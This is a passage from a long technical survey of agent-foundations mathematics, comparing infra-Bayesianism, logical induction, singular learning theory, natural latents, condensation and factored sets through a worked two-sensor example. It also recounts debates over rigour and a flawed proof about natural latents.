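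Every agent in this test also had the true kind of world among its hypotheses, so the test doesn't show what happens when realizability fails, which is the case credal sets are mainly meant to handle. The baselines didn't include an agent from robust reinforcement learning, an older field whose agents also plan for the least favourable of several models, so the results can't show what the infra-Bayesian update adds to ordinary worst-case planning. The infra-Bayesian agent also maximizes its worst-case reward, but the experiment scores it on regret.

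### Choosing a criterion for a particular use

Regulators face the same choice when they can't assign probabilities to a danger, and they have no agreed answer either. Sunstein (2024) calls the closing paragraphs of *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

For a specific system, the choice between the criteria depends largely on what determines the unknown quantity. If Y's error rate is stable, engineers can test the sensor. With a true rate of 20%, the sensors would agree in about 79 of 100 trials, which would be strong evidence that the rate is below 50%. If the agent may rely on that evidence, copying X is the better choice under both criteria. If an opponent controls the error rate and can change it after the test, the trials don't show that the rate will stay below 50%, and only the fixed guess is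 safe. The fixed guess does worse than copying X by 0.294 per guess if the average error rate is really 20%, and better by 0.49 per guess if Y is always wrong. Whether to use it depends on how plausible the opponent is, which again requires a judgement of probability.

A fairer experiment would leave the true environment out of every agent's hypotheses, give all the agents the same computing power, and include Bayesians with broad priors as well as robust reinforcement learning agents. It would also help to know whether some prior that an agent can compute with gives the same guarantees as a class of credal sets. If so, infra-Bayesianism would be a convenient way to design Bayesian agents for these problems. If not, agents with limited computing power would have a reason to use credal sets, and the complete class theorems do not address that reason. The requirement that agents be able to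 learn may also narrow the choice of decision rule. For some natural classes of hypotheses, agents can learn with maximin or the Hurwicz rule, and apparently also with rules that assume the unknown is favorable to the agent. It is an open question whether any other kind of rule allows learning, and if none does, that would be a new argument for maximin.

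## Exact, limiting and approximate theorems

The research programs also differ in the kind of theorem they count as a result. Garrabrant's theorems about factored sets and Cartesian frames are exact, with no error terms. For example, two partitions are either orthogonal or they aren't. Other theorems describe the limit of infinite time or data, such as the theorem that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible reward. Approximate theorems cover finite systems and bound the error.

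Approximate theorems vary in how much information they give. Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee gives a number of bits for any pair of latents. Kosoy's regret bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how quickly regret can grow but not how large it may be after a given number of rounds.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners are uncertain about such facts until they calculate them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners who have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

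On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a logical language, and the price serves as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A slow deductive process publishes theorems as it proves them. *Traders* buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a program that chooses its trades for day n in time polynomial in n, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices.

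Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. The trader risks a limited sum until the proof appears, and gains 50 cents every day from then on. More generally, a trader *exploits* the market if its net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit across all valuations of its shares that are consistent with the theorems published so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*.

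Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm combines more and more traders, each with a limited budget, into a single "trading firm". On each day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

Many guarantees follow from the criterion:

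- Every price converges. If one didn't, a trader could buy whenever it was low and sell whenever it was high, for ever.
- The limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution, with probability 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.
- If a polynomial-time program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof won't appear until much later.
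- If a sequence of statements looks random to every efficient method, the prices approach the frequency with which the statements are true.

Suppose a known program determines both sensors' readings in every round, but runs too slowly for anyone to learn round n's readings by day n. The sensors agree in 98.02% of rounds, and no efficient method can pick out a set of rounds with a different rate. The price of "the sensors agree in round n" on day n then approaches 0.9802.

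The theorem doesn't show how long this takes. A statistician could estimate the agreement rate from 1,000 independent rounds with a standard error of about 0.0044, but the logical induction criterion provides no such figure. An inductor still meets the criterion if we replace its prices on any finite number of days with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A real system runs for only finitely many days, so no record of its prices, however bad, could show that it violates the criterion.

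"Logical Induction" also proves that no computable rate of convergence holds for all theorems. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and any chosen level below 100%, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that level. We could then decide whether any given statement is provable by running two searches, one for a proof and one for a level and a day after its deadline on which the price is still too low. If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles below 100%, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in general, so the supposed program can't exist. Computable rates may still exist for narrower classes of theorems.

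Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests that the criterion could still be useful to an agent that needs to estimate, before a proof is available, whether another program will cooperate.

Proofs of cooperation have a similar gap. FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate with each other. The original version searches through proofs of any length. Andrew Critch showed that versions limited to proofs of length k cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for a specific proof system as an open problem, because it would give a proof length sufficient for cooperation, rather than only establishing that one exists.

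### The free energy of a singular model

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also describes a limit, but it gives the rate at which a quantity grows. A model is *singular* if, roughly, some changes to its parameters don't affect its predictions. Neural networks are typically singular.

Suppose a Bayesian has a prior over the parameters w of a model and sees n data points. The average probability that the model gives to the data, weighted by the prior, is the *evidence* Z_n. The *free energy* is F_n = −log Z_n, so a model that predicts the data well has a low free energy. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that it equals the expected training loss after updating plus a measure of how far the updated beliefs have moved from the prior. Watanabe proved that

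F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n·L_n(w₀) | The total loss on the data of the best parameters, w₀ |
| λ log n | The cost of complexity; λ is called the learning coefficient |
| (m − 1) log log n | A smaller correction; m is a whole number called the multiplicity |
| O_p(1) | A remainder that does not keep growing with n, but whose size the formula leaves open |

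The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely we have to set the parameters. The share of the prior whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2, which gives the Bayesian information criterion that statisticians use to choose between models. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller. According to *Dead Directions* (2026), the expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible loss by about λ/n, where n is the number of training examples.

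The two-sensor example becomes singular if an observer sees X and Y but never Z, and doesn't know the sensors' error rates, a and b. The probabilities of the readings depend only on how often the sensors disagree, which is a + b − 2ab. Error rates of 1% and 1% therefore give the same predictions as 0% and 1.98%. The model has two parameters, but λ is 1/2 because only one combination of them matters. After 1,000 rounds, the complexity term is about 3.5 nats, compared with 6.9 for a regular model with two parameters.

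If the sensors agree exactly half the time, at least one of them must be wrong half the time, and the other could have any error rate. The best parameters therefore form two crossing lines. λ is still 1/2 but m is 2, so the complexity and correction terms add up to about 1.5 nats after 1,000 rounds. If the sensors agree in exactly 500 of those rounds and the prior is uniform, a direct calculation gives 1.8 nats. The difference of 0.3 nats comes from the remainder, which the formula doesn't specify.

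Alignment researchers use the formula to study which solutions a network learns, and when. It predicts a trade-off between fit and simplicity when applied to separate regions of parameter space. Suppose one region has a λ of 10, and another has a λ of 15 but fits better by 0.01 nats per data point. If we ignore the smaller terms, a Bayesian favours the simpler region up to about 4,200 data points and the better-fitting one after that. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* applies this kind of reasoning to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it suddenly starts to do well on new data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory from supervised learning to reinforcement learning.

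The theorem has demanding conditions, listed in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026): the data must be independent draws from one distribution, the set of parameters must be closed and bounded, and the loss must be an analytic function of the parameters. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, note that most of the theory also assumes a fixed number of parameters while the data grow without limit. Those results therefore don't directly apply to networks with more parameters than data points.

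Wang and Yang instead derive error bounds that hold for finite data and depend on λ. In their examples, which include some neural networks, these bounds are much tighter than classical ones. A limiting theory can thus lead to approximate theorems, although Wang and Yang needed new assumptions and a new proof. Their bounds still apply to a Bayesian-style distribution over parameters, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step. Levine considers it an open question whether Watanabe's formula predicts which solution gradient descent selects.

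### Combining different kinds of theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob are both logical inductors, and they use natural latents to describe the readings that the slow program will eventually produce. Wentworth and Lorell's bound on the error in translating between their concepts depends on how far apart Alice's and Bob's probabilities are. Logical induction implies that both will eventually assign probability 0.9802 to the sensors agreeing, but it doesn't bound the difference between their probabilities on any particular day. The combined theorem would therefore show only that translation eventually becomes possible.

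Exact theorems are even harder to combine with approximate ones, because the exact conditions may never hold in practice. For example, Garrabrant's argument that Z comes before X fails if X's error rate differs at all between the two values of Z. If the rates were 1% and 1.1%, a researcher would need more than 300,000 readings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. The two sensors also have no exact natural latent, so a theorem about exact natural latents wouldn't apply to them.

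To use an exact theorem on a real system, someone has to prove that its conclusion nearly holds when its condition nearly holds. Lorell's computer-checked proof of August 2026 shows this kind of result for any latent for two observables with finitely many values. It shows that some function of the observables has a total error, under the deterministic definition, of at most a fixed constant times the latent's total error under the stochastic definition. Each total includes both mediation and redundancy errors.

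A reader of the proof wanted a stronger theorem that didn't add the errors together. The function would have to mediate at least as well as the original latent, and its redundancy error would be at most a constant times the latent's. Another reader posted a counterexample from Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5. The counterexample uses two noisy bits like our sensors.

The stochastic latent reveals the reading of X with probability p, independently of both readings, and otherwise reveals nothing. When it reveals X, the sensors share no further information, and when it reveals nothing, they still share all 0.860 bits. Its mediation error is therefore 0.860(1 − p). Someone who has read X learns nothing about Y from the latent. Someone who has read Y has 0.140 bits of uncertainty about X, which the latent removes with probability p, so the redundancy error is 0.140p.

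A deterministic latent here is a function of the two readings. A constant function has a mediation error of 0.860, which is slightly too high whenever p is above zero. Any other function has a redundancy error of at least 0.140. The four pairs of readings can be arranged in a square so that neighbouring corners differ in one reading. Each side whose ends have different values of the function adds 0.070 bits to the redundancy error. A non-constant function has at least two such sides, because its value must return to where it started after a full trip around the square. The reading of X itself reaches the minimum of 0.140 and mediates perfectly.

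The ratio of the redundancy errors is thus 0.140 / 0.140p, or 1/p:

| p | Mediation error of the stochastic latent | Its redundancy error | Lowest redundancy error of a function that mediates as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.430 | 0.070 | 0.140 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.140 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0014 | 0.140 | 100 |

As p approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, so no constant bounds it. The coin flip lets a stochastic latent lie anywhere on the line between revealing nothing and revealing X, but a function of the readings must do one or the other.

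Any fixed slack keeps the ratio bounded in this example. If the function's mediation error may be up to 0.01 bits higher than the latent's, the constant function qualifies whenever p is at most about 0.0116, and it has no redundancy error. For larger p the ratio is still 1/p, which is below 86. If the function may instead have up to twice the latent's mediation error, the ratio stays below 2. The reader who had proposed the stronger theorem accepted that it was false and began looking for a weaker version.

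Lorell's theorem still holds because it allows one kind of error to replace the other. When p is 0.01, the total error is about 0.85 bits for the stochastic latent and 0.140 bits for the reading of X.

Even an explicit bound can be too loose to help. The hidden bit Z has a total stochastic error of 0.119 bits. If the constant in the theorem were 10, the theorem would guarantee a function with a total error of at most 1.19 bits. This guarantee would be useless for two sensors, because a constant function already has a total error of 0.86 bits. With three sensors in each group, the same constant would give a useful bound of about 0.05 bits.

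### Wentworth and his critics

In 2023, several researchers criticized Wentworth's earlier work on natural abstractions because its theorems seemed weaker than the claims in the prose around them. One of these theorems, the Telephone Theorem, concerns information passed along a chain of variables, as in the children's game. In the limit of an infinitely long chain, the only information that survives is what the later links preserve perfectly.

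Suppose each sensor in a long chain copies a bit from the one before it and is wrong 1% of the time. The reading carries 0.56 bits of information about the original bit after 10 steps and 0.013 after 100, and the amount approaches zero as the chain grows. The limit alone doesn't show how much information remains after a given number of steps, which someone with a finite chain would want to know.

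Soares tried for a long time to get a finite version of the theorem from Wentworth, without success. He objected that we can't learn anything about a concept such as "window" from a theorem about infinitely many variables, because there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth had said he worked like a physicist, without waiting for mathematicians to settle every technicality. Soares replied that physicists use equations that work well in finite cases and ignore complaints about infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem worked only at infinity. Soares also worried that other researchers might trust a confident claim in English because they assumed a theorem supported it. He still admired Wentworth's intuitions and wanted the work to continue.

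Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner also criticized the reliance on infinite limits. They added that several key claims lacked theoretical support, that the definitions depended on how one divides the world into variables, and that nobody had run a major experiment on the central hypothesis.

Wentworth agreed with much of this and admitted that one of his claims had been too strong, but he defended his way of working. He argued that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality, because a precise proof about the wrong definition is wasted effort. He also thought that academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, even when this slows the search for the truth. He had given only sketches because he already knew that finite approximations mattered but did not yet know how to handle them.

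One of the critics agreed that formalizing the wrong setting helps little, but he thought more precision would get Wentworth to true and useful results faster. Without it, he thought, researchers can think about important problems for years without producing anything that others can use. He also expected most of the work to be finding meaningful finite statements, while Wentworth's writing had suggested that much of the theory was finished. Wentworth conceded that the finite case had been harder than he expected. Another commenter had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics to him as tentative.

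Later work partly supports both sides. The translation guarantee of 2025 applies to finite systems and gives explicit error bounds, as the critics had wanted. But it uses mediation and redundancy instead of infinite chains, so making the earlier theorems fully rigorous might have had little lasting value. The faulty proof about deterministic latents, which took a year to replace, does support the critics' call for more precision.

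The dispute is partly about how researchers describe their theorems. *Logical Induction*, which Soares co-wrote, also gives guarantees about limits, but it acknowledges this in its introduction. The newer bounds for natural latents apply to finite data, but nobody has yet used them to show that a concept like "window" is natural.

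## Which translations between the formalisms have been proved

A *translation theorem* shows how to turn objects or statements of one formalism into those of another. Such theorems are hard to state when two formalisms leave out different things. The table shows what each primitive describes on its own.

| Primitive | What it describes directly | What researchers must add | What it omits from the two-sensor example |
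|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction histories (infra-Bayesianism, AIXI) | What the agent saw and did, in order | Probabilities or sets of them, goals | The hidden bit, which the agent never sees |
| Random variables (natural latents) | Probabilities, and how much one variable reveals about another | Time, choices, goals | The guess, the reward and the direction of influence |
| Partitions (factored sets) | Independent sources, and which variables come first | Probabilities, goals | The 1% error rate |
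| Frames | What the agent can choose, control and observe | Probabilities, time, goals | The error rate, and the hidden bit unless the worlds record it |
| Programs | How briefly someone can describe a particular string | A reference machine, choices, goals | Almost everything about a single round |

These differences can be easy to miss when formalisms share a word, such as "history". An *interaction history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far, such as "X read 0, the agent guessed 0, Y read 0", and it gets longer every round. A *factor history* is a set of factors and doesn't grow. The factor history of Y's reading, for example, always consists of the hidden bit and Y's error bit.

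The same drawing can also mean different things in different formalisms. Wentworth and Lorell use the same graphs as Pearl, but only to express equations about probabilities. In their notation, a distribution satisfies a graph to within ε if its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the product specified by the graph is at most ε. Three independent coin flips therefore satisfy every graph on those variables. The fork X ← Z → Y and the chain X → Z → Y are equivalent in this notation, but not in Pearl's.

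### Condensation

The most complete translation so far connects natural latents with condensation, a theory Eisenstat published in 2025. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), introduces the theory by contrasting it with compression. A compressed file is as short as possible, but people usually have to unpack it before they can answer even one question about its contents. Condensation measures how much someone has to read to answer each question, regardless of the total length.

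Demski imagines an information desk with notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. Visitors ask all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to minimize the text the clerk has to fetch. Facts that bear on two questions belong in a notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk would fetch them twice for a visitor who asked both.

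In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables called *givens*, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Y_S contributes to a particular set S of givens, and the latents that contribute to a given must together determine it exactly. One latent is *above* another if it contributes to all the same givens and at least one more. The cost of a set of questions Q is its *conditioned score*:

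score(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | the latents above Y_S), summed over every S that overlaps Q

The formula conditions on the latents above Y_S because the clerk always fetches those notebooks as well. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals this entropy for every possible Q. Otherwise, we can measure its error by the largest gap between them.

In the two-sensor example, visitors can ask for the reading of X, the reading of Y, or both. The answers have entropies of 1, 1 and 1.140 bits respectively. The table shows how many extra bits the clerk must fetch under three ways of organizing the notebooks.

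| Shared notebook | Separate notebooks | Extra for X | Extra for Y | Extra for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The two readings | 0 | 0 | 0.860 |
| The hidden bit | Whether each sensor is wrong | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.021 |
| The reading of X | Whether Y differs from X | 0 | 0.140 | 0 |

The hidden bit gives the smallest maximum, 0.081 bits. No arrangement is perfect, because a perfect condensation requires each latent to be a function of any single given variable it contributes to. The sensors have no exact natural latent for the same reason.

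Some data don't even have a good approximate condensation. Suppose the three givens are the results of two fair coin flips and whether they match. Any two of the givens are independent, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. But with separate notebooks, a visitor who asks all three questions has to read 3 bits, although the answers contain only 2 bits of information. Demski explains that such problems arise because *interaction information* can be negative, which means learning a third variable can increase the information that two others share.

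Eisenstat's agreement theorem shows that two perfect condensations of the same givens must match, in the sense that any latent in one, together with all the latents above it, determines the corresponding set of latents in the other, and vice versa. A more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, in which some information may have leaked into neighbouring latents.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for conditions under which the general theorem gives strong bounds. One candidate, *almost perfect condensation*, requires that there are not too many latents, that any sufficiently large sample of the relevant givens nearly determines each latent, and that the latents are nearly independent except through those above them. If the latents also contribute to sufficiently different sets of givens, the latents of two such condensations should match one to one.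 Eisenstat describes this result without proof. In the worked example, each given is a sum of rolls of dice with unknown biases, and Eisenstat would like less artificial examples.

A looser match may be more realistic. If two people summarize a random walk by recording its position at different times, their records won't correspond one to one, but Eisenstat expects that a few of one person's records would nearly determine each of the other person's records.

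### From natural latents to condensation and back

In March 2026, Daniel C and Jeremy Gillen worked out how the two theories are related. They wrote that nobody had yet compared the theories mathematically, although Eisenstat's paper had noted their similar motivation. They did not have time to include all of their results.

One direction is short. Suppose Λ is a natural latent for X and Y. We put Λ in the shared notebook and each reading in a notebook of its own. A visitor who asks for X costs H(Λ) + H(X | Λ), which is the joint entropy of Λ and X. Subtracting the entropy of X leaves the excess, and a similar calculation works for both readings:

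excess for X = H(Λ | X)

excess for both = I(X; Y | Λ) + H(Λ | X, Y)

The first is a redundancy error of the natural latent. The second is the mediation error plus a term no larger than a redundancy error. So if every error of the natural latent is at most ε, the condensation has an error of at most 2ε. The construction also works for more than two observables. For the hidden bit, the formulas give 0.081 and 0.021, as in the table.

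In the other direction, we start with a condensation and collect all the latents that contribute to more than one observable. Given this collection, the observables are nearly independent. But the collection is only a *weak* natural latent, meaning we can nearly recover it from all but one of the observables, whichever one is missing, but perhaps not from a single observable.

The weak and ordinary definitions coincide for two observables and first differ for three. Suppose three displays show three hidden fair bits, A, B and C. The first display shows A and B, the second B and C, and the third A and C. If we tag each bit with the two displays that show it, the condensation is perfect, because describing one display takes 2 bits and describing two or three takes 3, which are exactly the entropies. The three bits together are a weak natural latent because any two displays reveal all of them,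 but they are not an ordinary one because each display leaves out one bit.

A condensation gives an ordinary natural latent only if nearly all the information that the observables share is in latents that contribute to all of them. The three displays together fail this condition because no bit appears on all three, so they have no exact natural latent. Any two displays meet it, and the bit they both show is a natural latent for that pair. This condensation therefore contains three natural latents, one for each pair. Condensation can represent concepts that apply to only some of the observables, whereas a natural latent summarizes what all of them share.

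The agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. If Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent for the same observables, each can build a perfect condensation with that latent at the top. Nothing is above the top latents, so the theorem implies that Alice's latent and Bob's latent determine each other.

This special case is symmetric, but in Wentworth and Lorell's main guarantee only Alice's latent has to be natural, and Bob's can be any mediator. Bob's latent may therefore produce a poor condensation, so the theorem about perfect condensations does not cover this case. Eisenstat's general theorem might cover it, because, like Wentworth and Lorell's bound, it requires independence of one person's latents and recoverability of the other's.

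Eisenstat and Wentworth differ more in philosophy than in mathematics. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is a universally correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat wants only to explain what different agents have in common. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation does not yet reflect this view, since it also identifies a correct set of latents under some conditions.

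### What exists for the other pairs

| Formalisms | What researchers have established | What does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs and factored spaces | Independent sources can generate every distribution a graph allows, and structural independence agrees with d-separation | A definite meaning for every intervention |
| Frames and factored sets | A factored set with two factors, plus a map to worlds, describes the same table as a frame | Which factor belongs to the agent |
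| Semimeasures and credal sets | Every semimeasure has a core, and for suitable rewards AIXI's value is the worst case over it | Ignorance about one bit with knowledge of the next |
| Natural latents and program length | The translation guarantee has a version for strings | Examples with few observations |
| Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents | Apparently no theorem | |
| Infra-Bayesianism and factored sets | Apparently no theorem | |

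Several of these translations work in only one direction. nLab describes another such case within infra-Bayesianism, where probability distributions are special cases of credal sets, which are special cases of infradistributions, the theory's general objects. A Bayesian's belief can therefore be restated in the theory, but restating a credal set as a single distribution requires adding information.

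Eisenstat has also announced a version of condensation based on Kolmogorov complexity. Demski's information desk is an informal sketch of this version, with strings in place of variables. But a program needs a whole bit to record a single coin flip, however biased the coin is. If each flip is a separate given, knowing the bias therefore saves no bits, even though it lowers the entropy of each flip. It does save bits if each given is a long batch of flips.

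The title of a December 2025 post by Daniel C describes abstraction as a generalization of the *algorithmic Markov condition*. This condition is a counterpart of the Markov condition for causal graphs, with strings in place of random variables and program lengths in place of entropies.

Kosoy's agenda also includes the unfinished translation from logic into sets of distributions. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* leaves open whether the obstacles to the higher-order version are mostly technical or have a deeper cause.

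### Factored sets and natural latents

Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists the paper on factored space models, which Eisenstat co-authored, alongside the work on natural latents and condensation. The research programs therefore already share a researcher and the topic of how a detailed variable relates to its summary.

Their exact definitions are also compatible. Suppose a partition Λ is a function of X and also a function of Y, and X and Y are orthogonal given Λ. By Garrabrant's fundamental theorem, X and Y are then independent given Λ in every product distribution over the factors, so Λ is an exact natural latent in all of them. Λ also comes before X and Y in Garrabrant's sense, because it is a function of each.

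This doesn't help with the two sensors, which have no exact natural latent except in extreme cases such as sensors that never err. A useful theorem would have to allow for noise, and one version has a one-line proof. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Λ, and X together with some noise factors F determines Λ. Then H(Λ | X) can't exceed the entropy of F, since F is the only further information needed to determine Λ from X. In the example, X and the error bit N1 together determine the hidden bit. If each sensor is wrong at most 1% of the time, the hidden bit therefore has no mediation error and redundancy errors of at most 0.081 bits, whether or not the coin that sets it is fair.

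That result covers only latents that make the observables exactly orthogonal. Extending it to other latents would require a definition of nearly orthogonal partitions. The definition would have to restrict the probabilities of the factors, because two partitions that share even one factor can be strongly dependent in some product distributions. This looks like unfinished work rather than a conflict between the theories. They complement each other, because Wentworth and Lorell need an agreed set of observables and Garrabrant does not start from a fixed list of variables.

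### Independence in a credal set

Infra-Bayesianism is harder to connect to either theory, because a credal set must contain every mixture of its members and mixing can destroy independence.

The obvious way to turn a factored set into a credal set, taking all its product distributions and their mixtures, loses the information in the factors. A distribution that is certain of one world is a product distribution, and mixtures of these include every distribution, so the credal set expresses total ignorance. A Cartesian frame has the same problem if the credal set contains every distribution over the environment's options, and copying X then guarantees nothing.

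A better method is to give each factor its own credal set, form every product of one distribution from each set, and include all mixtures of these products. Suppose two sensors each have an error rate between 1% and 20%. The lowest probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, the product of their lowest error rates.

A translation theorem could state that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when lower expectations multiply in this way for any credal sets on the factors and any non-negative rewards f and g, where f depends only on one partition and g only on the other. This follows quickly from Garrabrant's theorem. If the partitions have no factor in common, the worst case for f doesn't interfere with the worst case for g. Conversely, if each credal set contains only one distribution, the condition reduces to ordinary independence, and independence in every product distribution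 implies orthogonality.

The conditional version would be harder because it depends on how the agent updates its credal set, and the infra-Bayesian update rule also includes the reward in cases that did not happen. Infinite sequences, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses often describe, are probably a smaller obstacle, because *Countably Factored Spaces* extends factor histories, orthogonality and time to compact metric spaces, including the space of infinite bit sequences.

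### Natural latents for an infra-Bayesian agent

The closest published attempt to relate infra-Bayesianism to natural latents may be a blog post, *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025). In a Markov category, running a process and discarding the output is the same as never running it. For ordinary probabilities, this corresponds to the rule that they add up to 1. The post notes that infra-Bayesian probabilities can add up to less than 1, and suggests that running a process and discarding the output might then differ from never running it. This might help explain why infra-Bayesian agents can do well in puzzles like Newcomb's, where causality seems to work in unusual ways.

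The post describes the idea as a hunch that may not hold together, and offers no theorem. It mentions natural latents only as a recent theory built on the same kind of graph. The idea wouldn't apply to the credal sets in Kosoy's regret bounds, because these contain ordinary distributions whose probabilities add up to 1.

A translation theorem would first need definitions of mediation and redundancy for credal sets. Suppose the sensors X and Y are either each wrong 1% of the time or each wrong 20% of the time, perhaps depending on the weather, and their errors are independent in either case. The hidden bit is a perfect mediator under both distributions. But the credal set also contains their equal mixture, in which one sensor's mistake makes the other's more likely, so the sensors share about 0.006 bits of information given the hidden bit. Researchers would have to decide whether this counts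 as a mediation error. Under one definition of independence for imprecise probabilities, it would not, because that definition considers only the corner points of the credal set, which here are the two original distributions.

The simplest alternative is to take each error's largest value over the whole set. A version of the translation guarantee is then easy to prove if there are finitely many outcomes and a single credal set covers both readings and both agents' latents. Wentworth and Lorell's inequality holds for each distribution in the set, so if the largest errors are small, the entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is small under every distribution.

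That alone does not show that the same translation works throughout the set. For example, if Y's wiring might be normal or reversed, Y nearly determines the hidden bit in both cases, but by opposite rules. However, the credal set also contains the equal mixture of the two cases, in which Y gives no information about the hidden bit, so the largest redundancy error is a full bit. When the largest entropy of Alice's latent given Bob's is small, the minimax theorem guarantees a single, possibly randomized, translation for the whole set, with a probability of error of at most half that entropy in bits.

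Such a theorem would also connect concepts with rewards. If the translation is wrong with probability at most δ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on the translated concept lowers an agent's guaranteed reward by at most δ. An infra-Bayesian could use this kind of bound, and it addresses the complaint that entropy doesn't measure how harmful mistakes are.

The guarantee quickly becomes weak as beliefs become vaguer, though. If Y's error rate is between 0 and 20%, the hidden bit's largest redundancy errors are 0.081 bits for X and 0.722 bits for Y. If Bob uses a perfect mediator, the theorem promises only that the translation will be wrong at most 40% of the time. (If Bob's latent is the reading of Y, the true worst case is 20%.)

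If a belief is vague enough, no latent calculated from the readings can be natural. Suppose the credal set includes one distribution in which the two readings always match, with 0 and 1 equally likely, and another in which they are independent fair bits. Under the first, mediation requires the latent to distinguish "both read 0" from "both read 1", but under the second, redundancy requires the latent to be constant, because nothing else can be worked out from each of two independent readings. An agent could avoid the problem by treating the two cases as separate hypotheses with a different latent for each, but it would then have to specify the relation between the readings that it had meant to leave open.

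Of the missing translations, this one has the clearest conflict of assumptions. The comparison between condensation and natural latents was missing for only a few months, and two people produced it once they tried. Similar effort would probably produce worst-case definitions and bounds for credal sets. But Wentworth and Lorell assume that a good model accounts for everything its observables have in common, while Kosoy wants hypotheses that leave some relations unexplained so that a limited agent can compute with them. A translation theorem for such agents would also have to show that they have enough computing power to carry out the translation, and neither condensation nor the theory of natural latents considers how much computation is needed.

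## Who can check the proofs

When only a handful of people use a formalism, few can referee its proofs. In the learning-theoretic agenda, most of the people who could easily find a mistake in a proof either wrote the proof or work with someone who did. Researchers in other programs have to decide whether to rely on theorems they can't check themselves.

The best-documented case is Wentworth and Lorell's faulty proof about deterministic natural latents, in which two outsiders found the mistake.

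### A bounty for a missing theorem

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever two observables have a stochastic natural latent, they also have a deterministic one with comparable errors. They would accept the errors growing by a factor of two or three.

The theorem is easy to prove when the errors are zero. The possible pairs of values of X and Y then fall into blocks. Each value of X or Y belongs to only one block, and X and Y are independent within each block. Either variable alone determines the block's label, so the label is a deterministic natural latent.

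With small errors, the blocks no longer have sharp boundaries. One reader considered 32 coins with evenly spaced biases, each labelled with a five-bit number. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it in two batches of 200. Neither batch determines the last bits of the label, so the reader suggested keeping only the first bit. Either batch nearly determines that bit, but the two batches are not nearly independent given that bit. One has to keep enough bits for mediation but few enough for redundancy, and a general proof has to find such a compromise for every distribution.

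Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They wrote that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result. The first half of the proof contained a mistake, but readers congratulated them and asked detailed questions about the second half.

### The step that failed

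The first half relied on a separate post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). To resample a latent, we discard its value and draw a new one based only on one observable. In the two-sensor example, we could replace the hidden bit with a new bit that matches Y with probability 0.99. Once Y is known, X gives no further information about the new bit, so one redundancy error falls from 0.060 bits to zero. The other rises from 0.060 to 0.111 bits. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that this second error could never exceed nine times the larger original error.

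Their argument had three steps:

1. Replace the latent with a constant most of the time. This shrinks all the errors in the same proportion, so it is enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
2. When the errors are tiny, replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, which behaves like ordinary distance.
3. Get from the original distribution to the resampled one in three short moves. The total distance is at most three times the longest move, and squaring this gives the factor of nine.

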